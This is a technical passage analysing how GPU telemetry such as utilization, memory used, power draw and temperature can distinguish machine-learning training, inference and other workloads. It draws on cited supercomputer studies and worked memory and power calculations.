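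They label each reading as compute-bound or memory-bound with the roofline model, which compares a program's operations per byte with the chip's own ratio, as in the earlier example of a neural network layer. DCGM doesn't count operations or bytes, so they estimate both from the activity fractions. If an arithmetic unit was active for a fraction $a$ of the cycles and the memory interface for a fraction $d$, then

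$$\text{operations per byte} = \frac{a \times \text{peak arithmetic rate}}{d \times \text{peak memory bandwidth}}$$

A reading is compute-bound if its estimated number of operations per byte exceeds the GPU's peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. For example, if an 80 GB A100's matrix units are active for 30 percent of cycles and its memory interface for 50 percent, it performs an estimated 94 trillion operations and transfers 1,020 GB per second, or about 92 operations per byte. This is below the chip's ratio of 153, so the reading is memory-bound. Each job's category then depends on the shares of its readings that are compute-bound and memory-bound.

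By this rule, 81 percent of the jobs were memory-bound. These jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU hours.

The figure needs some care, because the two peaks appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. For a reading with one active arithmetic unit, the rule reduces to

$$a > d$$

A GPU with 2 percent arithmetic activity and 3 percent memory activity is classed as "memory-bound" because its memory activity is higher, even though its memory interface is idle 97 percent of the time and something else, perhaps the host, is limiting its speed. Many Perlmutter jobs leave the GPU idle for long periods. Single-node jobs, which make up 85 percent of the total, had a median GPU utilization of 38 percent. The 81 percent of jobs classed as memory-bound are best understood as jobs with more memory activity than arithmetic activity, and memory may not have limited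 some of them.

It also provides little evidence about neural networks. The 64-bit units were active in 48,113 of the jobs and the matrix units in only 21,165, which is consistent with a machine used mainly for scientific simulation. The label can't identify a network, because changing the network's batch size can change its label. With one reading every ten seconds, the rule also can't separate the arithmetic-heavy parts of a training step from the memory-heavy parts.

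### Machine-learning and traditional jobs

Cankur and colleagues used the 2023 Perlmutter data to compare the distributions of GPU utilization in machine learning and traditional computing jobs. They labeled a job as machine learning if the command that submitted it contained one of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "transformer", "training" or "inference".

Machine-learning jobs were relatively more common at average utilization below 10 percent or above 70 percent, while traditional jobs were more common in between. Cankur and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning jobs were either small tests or intensive training runs.

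Machine-learning jobs also had steadier utilization than traditional jobs. The study measures this by temporal imbalance, which is 1 minus the ratio of mean to peak utilization. Machine-learning jobs clustered around 0.2, meaning their average utilization was about 80 percent of their peak, while traditional jobs were concentrated near 0.9, where the average is about 10 percent of the peak.

Part of that difference may come from how people request GPUs. A job's score is that of its least steady GPU, so one nearly unused GPU with a single brief burst can push the score toward 1. Many Perlmutter jobs reserved all four GPUs of a node but used only one. If simulations did this more often, the score would separate the groups without measuring any difference in the computation itself.

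Temporal imbalance scores also depend on the formula. Sencan and colleagues, working on the same supercomputer a year later, reported no significant temporal imbalance for most jobs, while more than half of the 2023 jobs scored above 0.5. They combined three measures of variation and rescaled each one between the smallest and largest values in the data, so a few extreme jobs can push all the others toward zero. The two scores would give a classifier quite different information about the same series.

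Cankur and colleagues did not test workload identification in either of their Perlmutter studies. They trained no classifier, reported no accuracy on unseen jobs, and listed recognizing applications from these measures as future work. The keywords are also a weak source of labels, because a neural network started from a script called "run.py" could be labeled traditional, and training and inference get the same label.

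Even a clear difference in utilization between machine-learning jobs and other jobs may be of little use for identifying individual jobs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs are machine learning, and 40 percent of them average above 70 percent utilization, compared with 10 percent of the other jobs. An operator who flags every job above 70 percent will flag 40 machine-learning jobs and 90 others.

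## Memory used

Memory used depends on how much a program has to keep in memory, which is determined mostly by the size of the network and whether the job is training it. It can therefore provide information that measures of current activity, such as GPU utilization and memory utilization, do not. It is also easy to misread, because training a small network can take as much memory as running inference on a large one, and because much common software claims more memory than it needs.

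### What fills the memory

*ZeRO-Offload* (2021), a paper on training large networks with few GPUs, divides the memory of a training job into model states and residual states. Model states are the weights, the gradients from the backward pass and the optimizer state. For Adam, a widely used optimizer, this state includes two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Residual states are the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass), temporary buffers and free fragments too small to use.

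Large networks usually train in mixed precision. The GPU calculates with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, and the optimizer applies its updates to a separate 32-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), an earlier paper on the same problem, counts the bytes that this requires for each parameter (another name for a weight):

| Contents | Training with Adam | 16-bit inference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
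| 16-bit gradients | 2 bytes | none |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 bytes | none |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 bytes | none |
| Total per parameter | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. The count depends on the number formats, so a program that keeps its gradients in 32 bits needs 18 bytes.

Activations take memory beyond the 16 bytes per parameter, and that memory grows with the batch size. The layer from NVIDIA's guide, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, has 8.4 MB of 16-bit weights at any batch size. Its stored inputs take 1 MB for a batch of 512 examples and 10 MB for a batch of 5,120. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's weights fill only 3 GB, but standard software couldn't train it on a single 32 GB GPU. Its model states take 24 GB, which leaves 8 GB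 for activations and everything else.

During inference, a program can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Language models are a partial exception. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every layer needs two vectors, a key and a value, from each earlier token. Inference software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the size of the cache for 16-bit numbers:

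$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times 2$$

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last 2 is the bytes per number. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 2.6 MB per token, or about 5 GB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. Models that share keys and values between parts of a layer need much less.

### The same reading from different jobs

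Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes $7 \times 16 = 112$ GB, before activations, while inference takes $7 \times 2 = 14$ GB for the weights. An operator who knew the model's size could usually use this eightfold difference to tell training from inference. But operators normally don't know the size, and a server running inference on a 56-billion-parameter model also needs $56 \times 2 = 112$ GB for the weights.

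The cache can close the gap without a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 stores 0.52 MB in the cache per token. A server with 14 GB of weights reaches 112 GB once its cache holds about 187,000 tokens, or 91 conversations of 2,048 tokens each.

None of these jobs fits on one 80 GB card, so the readings also depend on how the developer splits the job. *ZeRO* introduced a method with three stages, which *ZeRO-Offload* summarizes. Stage 1 divides the optimizer state among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 divides the weights as well. For the 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the arithmetic gives these model states:

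| What the GPUs divide | Per GPU | Sum over eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB (too large) | 896 GB |
| Optimizer state | 38.5 GB | 308 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 26.3 GB | 210 GB |
| All model states | 14 GB | 112 GB |

In the last row, each of the eight training GPUs holds 14 GB, exactly as much as the weights take up on a single GPU serving the same model. Summing the eight readings doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving either, because the total depends on how many copies the developer chose to keep.

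Adapter fine-tuning can bring training's memory use close to that of inference, even on one GPU. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so only these need gradients and optimizer state. If the adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model have 20 million parameters, they take 0.32 GB at 16 bytes each. The total is then 14.3 GB, compared with 14 GB for inference. The fine-tuning job also stores activations for its backward pass, and the inference server stores a cache, either of which can take several gigabytes. An operator who looked for training jobs by their high memory use would probably miss this one.

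### Why the reading stays flat

A training job's need for memory rises and falls at every step, because activations accumulate during the forward pass and the backward pass frees them. This pattern would help a classifier, but memory used seldom shows it, even when polling is fast enough to capture it.

The memory-used counter shows roughly the most memory a job has needed so far because of the caching allocator, the part of a framework that manages GPU memory. When a PyTorch program frees an array, the allocator keeps the space for later requests instead of returning it to the driver. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* says that this unused memory "will still show as if used in nvidia-smi". For example, if a job has 30 GB of model states and its activations vary between 0 and 20 GB, it needs between 30 and 50 GB during each step, but nvidia-smi reports at least 50 GB from the first complete step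 onward.

The allocator also requests memory from the driver in coarse increments. According to *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022), it requests 2 MB when a program needs a new block of less than 1 MB, and 20 MB when the program needs between 1 and 10 MB. It rounds larger requests up to the next multiple of 2 MB. Small changes in a job therefore often do not affect the counter.

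Memory used can still change after start-up. Many networks request arrays of the same sizes at every step, so the allocator can reuse its old blocks. If the batch grows by even one example, some arrays no longer fit, and the allocator has to claim new blocks while parts of the old ones go unused. According to PyTorch, batched inference is a common case of this. A slow, stepwise rise might therefore point to an inference server whose batch size follows demand, though a training job with texts of varying length could produce the same pattern. When the GPU runs out of memory, the allocator releases unused cached blocks, which may appear as a sudden drop. Programmers can also trigger a release or set a threshold above which PyTorch starts to reclaim old blocks.

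### Software that reserves memory in advance

One might expect the memory used by a language-model server to follow the number of users. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) notes that the KV cache grows and shrinks as the model generates tokens. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so older servers reserved space for the longest possible answer to every request. If the limit is 2,048 tokens and the average answer is 500, about 75 percent of that space is wasted. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced PagedAttention to reduce this waste, along with vLLM, a program for serving language models. vLLM splits the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, assigns them as a conversation grows and takes them back when it ends. The survey calls this technique an industry norm.

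But vLLM hands out these blocks from a pool that it reserves at start-up. A reply in vLLM's discussion forum, under the title *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, explains that the server claims the maximum possible amount for cache blocks and fills them later. Traffic changes how full the pool is, which NVML can't see. vLLM's *gpu memory utilization*, a guide to a related product, gives the size of the reservation:

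$$\text{requested memory} = \text{total GPU memory} \times \text{chosen fraction}$$

The fraction covers weights and cache together and defaults to 0.9 in vLLM. At that setting, an 80 GB card shows about 72 GB in use whether the model has 1 billion parameters (2 GB of weights) or 30 billion (60 GB), and whether it has one user or a hundred. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* advises customers to choose the largest fraction that runs stably, since a larger cache lets the server handle more requests at once. The setting's name, `gpu_memory_utilization`, adds to the confusion over that term because it refers to the amount of memory occupied, not to NVIDIA's counter.

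Two frameworks that developers also use for training reserve memory as well:

| Software | Default behavior | What memory used mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Claims memory as needed and keeps what the program frees | The job's peak need so far |
| TensorFlow | Maps nearly all memory of every GPU it can see | The size of the card |
| JAX | Reserves 75 percent at the first operation | The size of the card |
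| vLLM | Reserves 90 percent for weights and cache | The size of the card and the operator's setting |

TensorFlow's *Use a GPU* has an example program that multiplies two matrices of six numbers each. According to the log, TensorFlow set up 13,638 MB for it on the first of four 16 GB T4 GPUs. Users can set TensorFlow to claim memory gradually, but it still doesn't release any. The 75 percent in the table comes from JAX's *GPU memory allocation*, and users can turn that reservation off with one environment variable.

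Many jobs do not reserve most of a GPU's memory. Cankur and colleagues found that 55 percent of the Perlmutter jobs that requested 80 GB GPUs never used more than half of the memory. Those jobs were very unlikely to be running TensorFlow, JAX or vLLM with default settings. Perlmutter mainly serves scientific users, though, and reservations would probably be more common on a cluster that mostly runs language-model servers.

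Memory reservations might also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose that in a test dataset all inference jobs run on vLLM and all training jobs use PyTorch with modest batches. A reading near 90 percent of capacity would then identify inference almost perfectly, but only because the classifier had learned to recognize vLLM. It would fail on a training job that fills the card, or on an inference server that reserves less memory.

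### Variants of one network

Memory used is likely to perform best in experiments that compare variants of a network under fixed settings, such as some of the classes in the MIT benchmark. Doubling the width of an image network roughly doubles the activations for each example and quadruples the number of weights. In an invented case, the narrow version has 5 million parameters and 0.1 GB of activations per example, and the wide version has 20 million and 0.2 GB. Model states take 16 bytes per parameter.

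| | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow version | 1.7 GB | 3.3 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Wide version | 3.5 GB | 6.7 GB | 13.1 GB |

If the experimenters train both versions with a batch size of 32, a single threshold at 5 GB separates them perfectly. The caching allocator keeps each reading nearly constant, so a short window of telemetry is enough. Power and utilization might barely differ if both versions keep the GPU busy.

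The threshold stops working once users choose their own batch sizes. The narrow version with a batch of 64 and the wide one with a batch of 32 differ by only 0.2 GB, and a different image size or software version could easily change memory use by more than that. Some users also raise the batch size until the card is nearly full, and then every variant uses about the same amount of memory. High accuracy on fixed settings is therefore weak evidence of how well memory used would identify the same networks on a cluster where people tune their own jobs. Testing that would require training data with several batch sizes per network and test jobs with batch sizes that are not in the training data.

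### Allocated memory and power

One reason to log memory used alongside power is that the two are only weakly related. In *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2024 telemetry from Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 560 nodes of four 40 GB A100s each. They combined readings taken every five seconds with job scheduler records and calculated correlations across jobs that each used at least 10 nodes.

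The amount of memory a job allocated had almost no correlation with its power draw, and very little with its GPU utilization or memory utilization. Jobs with higher utilization of either kind tended to draw more power. Allocated memory was also steadier than either utilization reading. More than half of the jobs had a temporal imbalance of at most 0.2 for allocated memory, meaning that their average allocation was at least 80 percent of its peak. For memory utilization, more than half had a score above 0.6. About 70 percent of jobs allocated no more than a quarter of a node's GPU memory.

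Cornelius and colleagues conclude that allocating memory doesn't in itself affect power use. Their correlations alone can't establish this, because jobs with large allocations may differ from other jobs in ways that hide an effect. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment, at least for idle GPUs. Vadari measured the power of an H100, an A100 and an L40S, first with no program attached and then with a program that had opened a CUDA context, the session through which it uses the GPU. He then filled the memory in stages, to a maximum of 40 to 72 GB depending on the card, and recorded power for 20 minutes at each stage.

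Opening the session raised power by 26 to 66 W, because the GPU switched to a high clock speed. Filling the memory changed power by less than 1 W on every card. The result was the same for a language model with 7 billion parameters as for empty arrays, because memory chips of this type must constantly refresh all their cells, whether or not the cells hold useful data. On a busy GPU, reading and writing data uses energy, but how much depends on the traffic and not on the amount stored.

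Memory used can therefore contain information that power lacks. The weak correlation doesn't prove that this information helps to identify a workload, since a random number would be just as unrelated to power. The memory arithmetic is a better reason to expect that it helps. On Vadari's H100, an idle program drew about 121 W whether it had 16 GB or 64 GB allocated. An operator who saw only power could tell that a program was attached to the GPU, but would need memory used to tell which amount it held.

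## Power draw

GPU utilization can't distinguish a loop on one SM from a matrix multiplication on all 108, but power draw can. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) set a test program's power draw to whatever level they chose by varying the share of a GPU's SMs that did arithmetic.

### Why power follows computation

A transistor uses energy mostly when it switches, because each switch charges or discharges a small stretch of wiring. For a whole chip, engineers approximate the power as

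$$P = \alpha\,C\,V^2 f + P_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $f$ is the clock rate, $V$ the supply voltage, $C$ the capacitance of all the circuits that could switch, and $\alpha$ the share of them that switches in an average clock cycle. $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the power drawn by leakage current and by circuits that never stop, such as those that refresh the memory.

A workload affects power mainly through $\alpha$, which is high when the matrix units are busy and low when they wait for data. The numbers in a calculation also affect power, since multiplying zeros flips few bits. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of two NVIDIA chips under different power limits, therefore uses random test data to push the draw as high as possible. Moving data also takes energy, and a number from device memory travels over much longer wires than one already inside an SM. The power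 reading includes the memory, so it stays well above idle during a memory-bound job.

The GPU also changes its own voltage and clock. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller on each GPU lowers both when a kernel needs little arithmetic or when the chip approaches its rated power. Because the formula squares the voltage, a 20 percent drop in clock and a 10 percent drop in voltage reduce the switching term to $0.8 \times 0.9^2 = 0.65$ of its former value, even though the program hasn't changed.

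In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and an average peak of 696 W in a stress test, close to the rated 700 W. Most workloads draw between these values. Nearly all of the power becomes heat, so temperature follows power draw with a delay.

Mean power draw saturates, as GPU utilization does, though a job has to work the chip much harder to reach the ceiling. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs of language models on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Larger models, larger batches and longer texts all raised power until the GPU neared its limit. Beyond that point, extra work made the job take longer but hardly changed the power.

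### One training step

Wang and colleagues use fine-tuning to represent training in general because both go through the same steps. In each run, power draw plateaus twice before the training loop begins, first while the process starts and then while it initializes the GPU software.

The forward pass of a training step produces a short stretch of high power. The backward pass lasts longer, because it needs about twice the arithmetic, and its power varies more. Many developers use gradient accumulation, which repeats both passes on several small batches and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The power trace then has a fast cycle from the small batches and a slower one from the updates. When the program saves a checkpoint, computation largely stops and power drops to near the level of a GPU that is ready for work but idle.

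During the optimizer update, the GPU does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so its memory sets the pace and power usually falls. The dip can be very short. With the mixed-precision layout from the previous section, Adam reads 14 bytes per parameter (the gradient, the 32-bit weight and two averages) and writes 14 bytes (the new 32-bit and 16-bit weights and the new averages). For a model with 4 billion parameters on an H200, whose memory delivers 4.8 TB per second, that takes at least

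$$\frac{4\times10^9 \times 28\ \text{bytes}}{4.8\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 23\ \text{ms}$$

If power fell by 300 W for those 23 milliseconds, a one-second average would fall by only 7 W.

Training on many GPUs adds pauses in which they exchange gradients or weights. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 to 16 machines with four H100s each, and recorded power every 0.1 seconds. After about three minutes of loading, power fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing, communicating and moving data to and from the processors' memory. The standard deviation of total power rose in proportion to the number of machines, so it was about 8 times as large with 16 machines as with 2. If the machines had fluctuated independently, it would have been only about 2.8 times as large. Their power must therefore have risen and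 fallen together, at least in the larger swings, which include loading and evaluation as well as training steps.

In the same study, total power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW while the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on 16 machines. The swings were widest during evaluation, when the job stopped training and generated images to test the network. The most visible pattern in this profile therefore comes from a kind of inference. A classifier that recognized training by these swings could miss a training job that skips evaluation, or wrongly flag a server that generates images for customers.

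### Prompt processing and text generation

A GPU running a language model draws more power during prefill, when it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, than during decode, when it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill gives the matrix units many calculations to do for each weight fetched, so it is limited by arithmetic. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth because the GPU has to read the weights and the KV cache again for every token.

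Patel and colleagues described this contrast in POLCA, a 2023 study of language models in cloud data centers. Their main concern was headroom, the gap between the power that machines draw and the power they are rated for. Vercellino and colleagues summarize the results as about 3 percent headroom for training, because its peaks occur on all machines at the same time, and about 21 percent for inference, even though single servers also had high peaks. The peak power of one server is therefore a poor way to tell training from inference. It may be more useful to measure how closely the peaks of many machines coincide, but an operator needs to know which machines to compare.

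Newer traces show the same phases. When Jain and colleagues ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on an AMD MI300X, prefill took about one second and decode took a little over two, and the GPU drew clearly different amounts of power in each. The phases are less distinct on a busy server, which may process one user's prompt while it generates text for others.

Inference can also have a steady rhythm. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, the server kept a constant number of requests in progress, all with answers of the same length. The requests started and finished together, so the power pattern repeated at intervals close to the duration of one request. A classifier that treats regular repetition as a sign of training could mistake such a benchmark for a training job. With sparse or bursty requests, the GPU had no requests to process between arrivals, and the usual range of power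 widened from about 20 W to 1,100 W. The timing of requests, which depends on the users and not on the network, affected the shape of the trace more than any other factor in their inference tests.

The average level is ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for the power of an inference server, which for a single GPU at its normal clock and number format has the form

$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + S\,\sigma(z), \qquad z = a + b\ln N + c_1\ln n + c_2(\ln n)^2 + d\ln L$$

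$P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power draw with a model loaded and no requests, and $S$ is the range above it. $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, $n$ is the number of requests in progress, and $L$ is the average length of text in each. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The full version, which also covers several GPUs, had a median error of 2.7 percent over the 253 runs used for the fit.

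The formula predicts power well from the workload, but it can't recover the workload from a power reading. A reading gives at most one value of $z$, and many combinations of model size, requests and text length produce that value. For example, a small model with many users can draw as much power as a large model with few.

### Classifiers that use only power

The clearest early result comes from a server without GPUs. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, measured an IBM server's power draw at the wall socket 200 times a second while it ran six standard scientific benchmarks. They split the readings into overlapping four-second segments and computed features describing the level and shape of each segment, including the mean, the standard deviation and the three strongest frequencies. A nearest-neighbor classifier then gave each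 new segment the label of the most similar training segment.

Köhler and colleagues report macro-F1. F1 combines two shares for each class: the share of jobs given that label that belong to the class, and the share of the class's jobs that the classifier found. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The score was 98 percent when every benchmark ran with fixed settings, and about 85 percent in a second version of the benchmarks that also varied the number of parallel threads. It improved when they gave each thread count its own label. The classifier had partly learned the settings, much as a memory threshold might reflect the batch size.

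A much larger study used Summit, a GPU supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, built an open-set classifier, which can answer "unknown" when a job resembles none of its classes. They worked with data from 2021 in four steps:

1. They averaged the input power of each whole machine over 10-second windows, and then over all the machines in a job.
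2. They computed 186 features per job, mostly counts of how often power rose or fell by a given amount in each quarter of the run.
3. A neural network compressed these to 10 numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar jobs.
4. They trained the classifier on 80 percent of the grouped jobs and tested it on the rest.

Karimi and colleagues clustered about 200,000 jobs, then dropped groups that were small or mixed, which left 119 groups with about 60,000 jobs. The version of the classifier that must always choose a known class was right for 93 percent of jobs with 17 classes and 86 percent with all 119.

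The labels in this test come from the power profiles themselves. Each class is a group of jobs with similar power, whatever program they ran, so unrelated programs can share a class and one program may appear in several. An accuracy of 86 percent therefore means that the classifier can reproduce the clustering quickly, which is useful to an operator who plans cooling or electricity supply. It doesn't show how often power would reveal the program. The test also left out about 70 percent of the jobs, including those whose profiles were hardest to group.

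When Karimi and colleagues trained a classifier on earlier months and tested it on the following three, it identified known classes with 49 to 66 percent accuracy. It was better at detecting jobs that belonged to no known class, with 82 to 90 percent accuracy over the same period. The mix of jobs on a large machine evidently changes fast enough that an old classifier loses much of its value, even when its labels were derived from the same signal it uses as input.

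Jain and colleagues grouped 18 GPU workloads, from graph analysis to language models, by how often and how far their power rises. Their program, Minos, keeps only readings of at least half the GPU's rated power, divides each by the rated power, and calculates the share that falls into each bin between 0.5 and 2. It then groups workloads with similar shares. For example, if a 700 W GPU reports 200, 400, 500, 600 and 800 W, Minos discards the 200 W reading. With bins 0.25 wide, half of the remaining readings fall between 0.5 and 0.75, a quarter between 0.75 and 1, and a quarter between 1 and 1.25.

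Jain and colleagues argue that no single mean, median or peak is enough to describe a workload. In one of their examples, a materials simulation called LSMS leaves the GPU near idle most of the time and then produces brief, very high bursts, so almost none of its power readings are close to the mean. The Minos shares also lose information. They ignore the order of the readings, so they don't show any rhythm in the power draw, and they leave out readings below half the rated power, so they don't show how long LSMS sits idle.

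Minos uses known workloads in a new workload's group to predict how the new one will respond to a lower clock limit, with an average error of 4 percent for power. It isn't meant to identify programs. Some programs from different fields share a group, which helps with prediction but makes the programs harder to tell apart. The study also found that activity measurements group the workloads differently than power does, which suggests that power contains information those measurements lack.

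### Recognizing training on an H200

The best evidence that power alone can separate training, inference and other work comes from an external probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. The coil responds to changes in current, so it can't measure a constant draw. They sampled its output 10 million times per second for five seconds at a time.

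The dataset has 930 recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp ran seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, adapter fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation. They recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time, for a total of 680 recordings. The other 250 come from twenty-five non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, sorting, Fourier transforms and copying data.

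Each recording yielded 30 features, none of which depends on the signal's absolute strength. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. The other eight describe how the strength of the fluctuations changes over time, for example how regularly it repeats and what share of the window is quiet. One random forest classified workloads as AI or non-AI, and another distinguished training from inference. Each test used AI models that were absent from the forests' training data.

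The classifier correctly labeled 97 percent of recordings, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct for 54.8 percent, since 510 of the 930 recordings are training.

This is strong evidence that the shape of the power signal is informative, because the classifier had no access to its level. The coil removed the average draw, and the features removed any remaining information about scale. For full and adapter fine-tuning, the classifier also couldn't recognize training by batch size or text length, because each model's training and inference recordings use the same values for both. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute much of the result to the optimizer update, which is quieter than the forward and backward passes and has a different mix of frequencies.

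The inference recordings, however, contain only loops of forward passes that process prompts (prefill), with no text generation (decode). Decode, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory and draws less power than the phase before it. A server that alternates between prefill and decode would therefore also alternate between high and low power draw, and might resemble training more than any inference recording in the dataset does. The server's power draw may still alternate at a different frequency from training's, but a test would have to include generation.

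Other conditions were also favorable. Every training recording contains at least one full optimizer update, and Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the accumulation cycle of three models to fit it in five seconds. Most of the non-AI workloads are single operations in a loop, which are probably easier to recognize than a complete simulation with many phases. All recordings come from one GPU, so they include no communication between chips or variation between cards.

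Reducing the sampling rate made little difference to accuracy, which was still 94.6 percent at 38,000 samples per second, 256 times fewer than the highest rate in the comparison. This does not show that a slow power counter can do the same job, because 38,000 samples per second is still 38,000 times faster than a counter that an operator reads once a second.

In the H200 data, the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update are easiest to tell apart at frequencies below 200 Hz (cycles per second). Covering that range takes more than 400 readings per second, or more than two per cycle. One reading per second covers only frequencies up to 0.5 Hz, and the coil responds fully only above 34 Hz.

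Slow rhythms appear indirectly in the probe data, when the fast fluctuations strengthen and weaken with each training step. Even these rhythms are often too fast for a one-second counter. With gradient accumulation, one cycle of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 took 1.24 seconds (0.81 Hz). Averaging over one second would shrink a smooth swing at that frequency to about 23 percent of its size, and sampling once a second would make it appear to repeat about every 5.2 seconds. A 1.20-second cycle would appear to repeat every 6 seconds.

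One-second readings may still separate training from inference through slower changes, such as checkpoints or gaps between requests. The H200 study didn't test this. Rahman and Tajdari used one-second readings but combined power with eight other counters.

### What the built-in sensor averages and misses

The GPU's own power reading has further limits. On NVIDIA cards since the Kepler generation of 2012, the supply current passes through a small resistor, and a chip on the board works out the current from the voltage across it. Yang and colleagues tested this sensor on more than 70 GPUs by running their program, which switched between high and low power at exact intervals, and comparing the readings with those of an external meter.

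On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25 percent of the run time, so GPU activity during the other 75 percent had no effect on the reading. In one test on an A100, the same short kernel appeared to draw from 80 to 200 W, depending on when it ran. Over a long, irregular job, the sampled quarter should be fairly representative of the rest, so the mean is distorted less than the shape of the power trace. Short events are affected most, since the sensor can miss a 23-millisecond dip completely. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external meter, reports that energy researchers lengthen their kernels by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings, which an operator monitoring customers' jobs can't do.

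Yang and colleagues also found that the error was about ±5 percent, not the ±5 W given in NVIDIA's documentation at the time. For a GPU drawing 700 W, that is up to 35 W in either direction. In 2026, Vercellino and colleagues cited NVIDIA documentation that gives ±5 percent. Readings from two cards running the same job could then differ by up to 10 percent of the true value, enough to make a threshold unreliable if it separates two networks by a few watts. If a card's percentage error is the same at every power level, it doesn't affect shape features such as the coefficient of variation, because multiplying all readings by 1.05 changes the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

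The default power reading also changed between generations. According to NVIDIA's NVML documentation, it is a one-second average on Ampere and newer GPUs, except the A100, which returns an instantaneous value as older GPUs do. The V100s in the MIT Supercloud dataset predate Ampere, so their readings at 100-millisecond intervals can contain fast changes that the one-second average would smooth away on an H100, even with the same logging program. A classifier that relies on the shape of the power curve in the MIT data may do worse on H100s and newer GPUs for this reason alone.

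Operators with newer chips have some ways around the averaging:

| Reading | What it provides | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Default power draw on the H100 and newer | Average over the last second | Hides most changes within a training step |
| Instantaneous power draw, in drivers since spring 2023 | The latest value without the one-second average | One value per poll misses what happens in between |
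| Energy counter | Total energy so far; the difference between two readings gives the mean power between them | Too few readings still hide short events |
| Stored power samples | A history at 20-millisecond intervals | Covers rhythms only up to 25 Hz |

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the energy counter because the one-second average can't resolve short stretches of text generation. If the counter rises by 450 joules in one second, the mean power over that second was 450 W. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* used the history of power readings at 20-millisecond intervals on an H100. With this history, an operator could poll once a second and still collect about 50 power values each time. That would make training steps much easier to recognize, but the readings would only capture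 frequencies up to 25 Hz, which is below the range in which the H200 probe works best.

Datasets that mix these readings can mislead a classifier. Wang and colleagues logged their fine-tuning runs with the instantaneous reading and most of their inference runs with a smoothed average that weakens peaks shorter than a second. A classifier trained on both sets could get high accuracy by labeling sharp traces as fine-tuning and smooth ones as inference. That difference would come partly from the measuring software, and it would disappear on a cluster that logs every job the same way.

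## Temperature and clock speeds

A GPU's temperature follows its power draw with a delay, and its core clock responds to power draw only under certain conditions. Because both signals overlap with power, they are useful to a classifier only if they contain information that a power reading doesn't.

### A delayed, smoothed record of power

The simplest thermal model treats the GPU as one block with a single temperature $T$. The block gains heat at the rate of the power draw $P$ and loses heat to the surrounding air or water, which has temperature $T_a$:

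$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - \frac{T - T_a}{R}$$

$C$ is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the block by one degree. $R$ is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees above its surroundings at which the block settles for each watt. *ETCInfer* (2026), a scheduler for data centers, uses such a model to estimate how soon a busy GPU will have to slow down.

At constant power, the temperature settles at $T_a + RP$. After a sudden change in power, the gap between the current and the final temperature shrinks to 37 percent of its size in each time constant $\tau = RC$. If the power swings regularly with period $p$, the temperature swings with the same period, but only this fraction of the full effect remains:

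$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi\tau/p)^2}}$$

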